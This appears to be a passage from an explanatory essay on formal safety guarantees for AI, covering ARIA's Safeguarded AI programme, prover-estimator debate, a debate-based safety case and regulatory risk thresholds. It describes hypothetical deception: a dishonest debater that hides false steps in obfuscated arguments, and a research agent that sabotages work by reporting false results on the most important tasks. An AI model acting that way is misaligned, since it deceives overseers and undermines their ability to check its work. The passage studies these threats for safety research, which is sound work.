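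Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write such models, because engineers can then check and monitor the assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. They add that an AI could carry out complicated dangerous plans only if accurate models of the world were possible. But such an AI needs a model good enough for only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan that could cause harm. The AI can also correct mistakes as it goes.

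### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. ARIA's first plan for it, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

*Safeguarded AI*, the programme director's revised plan (Ammann, May 2026), explains two changes to the programme. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized models to building tools for proof and modelling. ARIA (2025) had reported that it would probably have selected no teams for the next phase of the training work, because it expected many of the capabilities needed to arrive by default. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper also became less likely, so the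 programme now aims to make society more resilient.

The programme will end in late 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. Its precedent is a US defence project in which formally verified software, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take so much work that they suited only small systems, but Ammann expects AI agents to change this. A small, trusted program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

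People still have to check the specification and its assumptions, and Ammann argues that trust will depend increasingly on these as proofs become easier to produce. The programme has begun with software, where the critics' objection is weakest because a program's behavior depends on far fewer unknown facts than a hospital's. It still plans to move on to physical systems such as energy grids and medical devices. Its near-term guarantees would cover software that AI helps to write, but would not show that a general-purpose AI agent is safe.

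### Debate and the problem of hidden errors

None of these methods helps much when people can't tell whether an AI's answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue about an answer and a human judges. A debater can split a hard claim into smaller ones and the opponent can challenge one of them, and this can repeat until the dispute is about something a person can check.

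A dishonest debater can defeat this scheme by hiding its errors. It might present an argument with 500 steps, a few of them false but practically impossible to find. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to the flaw. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), one system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each of these a probability instead of having to find a false one. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

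Suppose the estimator gives each of the 500 steps a probability of 0.99. If the steps were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be less than 1%, so the estimator can reject the conclusion without locating an error. If the prover can't find the false steps either, it has little to gain by disputing the estimates, because 0.99 is nearly right even for a true step.

An honest prover would have the same problem with an argument of this shape. Even if all 500 steps were true, the conclusion would look improbable if the estimator could only assign each step a probability of 0.99. The theorem therefore requires stability, which means roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs only 480 of its 500 steps to be true would meet this requirement, much like the fault-tolerant designs that Filan had in mind. A long mathematical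 proof in its usual form would not, because one false step invalidates it.

For claims with stable arguments, the honest debater can win using about as much computing power as its opponent, so obfuscation no longer gives the dishonest debater an advantage. The theorem also assumes that the human judges the smallest claims correctly and that the debaters play the game well. It doesn't give the probability that a particular trained network will lie. It is also unknown how many of the questions people would want to ask have stable arguments.

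### From an ideal game to a deployed system

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

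The case has four main claims:

- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The deployment can tolerate some errors.

Debate theory supports the second claim, but only for ideal play. The first needs evidence that training explored enough strategies, because an agent could avoid trying the honest behavior that training would have rewarded. For the third, the developer keeps training the agent during deployment so that new kinds of task don't gradually make it less honest. The sketch resembles Kosoy's Plan B because its theorem covers only an idealized version of the method.

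The fourth claim requires a number. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 tasks and is dishonest in at most 1% of them. That limit of 100 is reassuring if serious harm would require 1,000 sabotaged results, but useless if one false result could persuade the company to release a dangerous model. An average also doesn't show which tasks the errors affect, and an agent that wanted to do harm would choose the most important tasks.

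Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers will need much better techniques before relying on it. They value the sketch as a way to find research problems, and it became the basis of the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. This is the kind of design guidance that loose bounds provided in other fields. Research on debate theory identified obfuscation as a weakness, and the sketch shows which further results a developer would need.

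*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that such work has diverged from established safety engineering. In older industries, a safety case covers a system's whole life and explains how its operators will reduce particular hazards. Alignment safety cases rarely do this, or do it insufficiently, although their proponents cite the older practice to justify them. Following that practice for the research agent would mean tracing what happens after a false result, including who would check it and what decision it could affect.

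### What companies and regulators ask for

A bound can certify a system only if someone has set a threshold for the bound to meet. The frameworks that AI companies and regulators had adopted by 2025 mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which Dalrymple and colleagues use in their paper, were an early example. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. The level determined which precautions were appropriate.

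Regulators have taken a similar approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls on developers to define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by capability. They may estimate the risk in numbers, ranked categories or words. California's SB 53, enacted the same year, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose the thresholds.

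A developer can meet requirements like these with tests and a structured argument. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause a given harm, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have developed a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The argument needs no theory of the model's goals, but it no longer holds once the model has the ability. The developer must then argue that the model won't use the ability or that safeguards will prevent the harm. A failed attempt to provoke bad behavior is much weaker evidence for either claim.

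Dalrymple and colleagues want societies to set numerical limits, such as how many accidents of each size are acceptable per year. Showing that a system meets such a limit may be as hard as it is in aviation, but researchers would at least know how tight a bound has to be. Without a limit, a developer who proved that an agent's risk was below one in 10,000 would have no official standard to compare that figure with.
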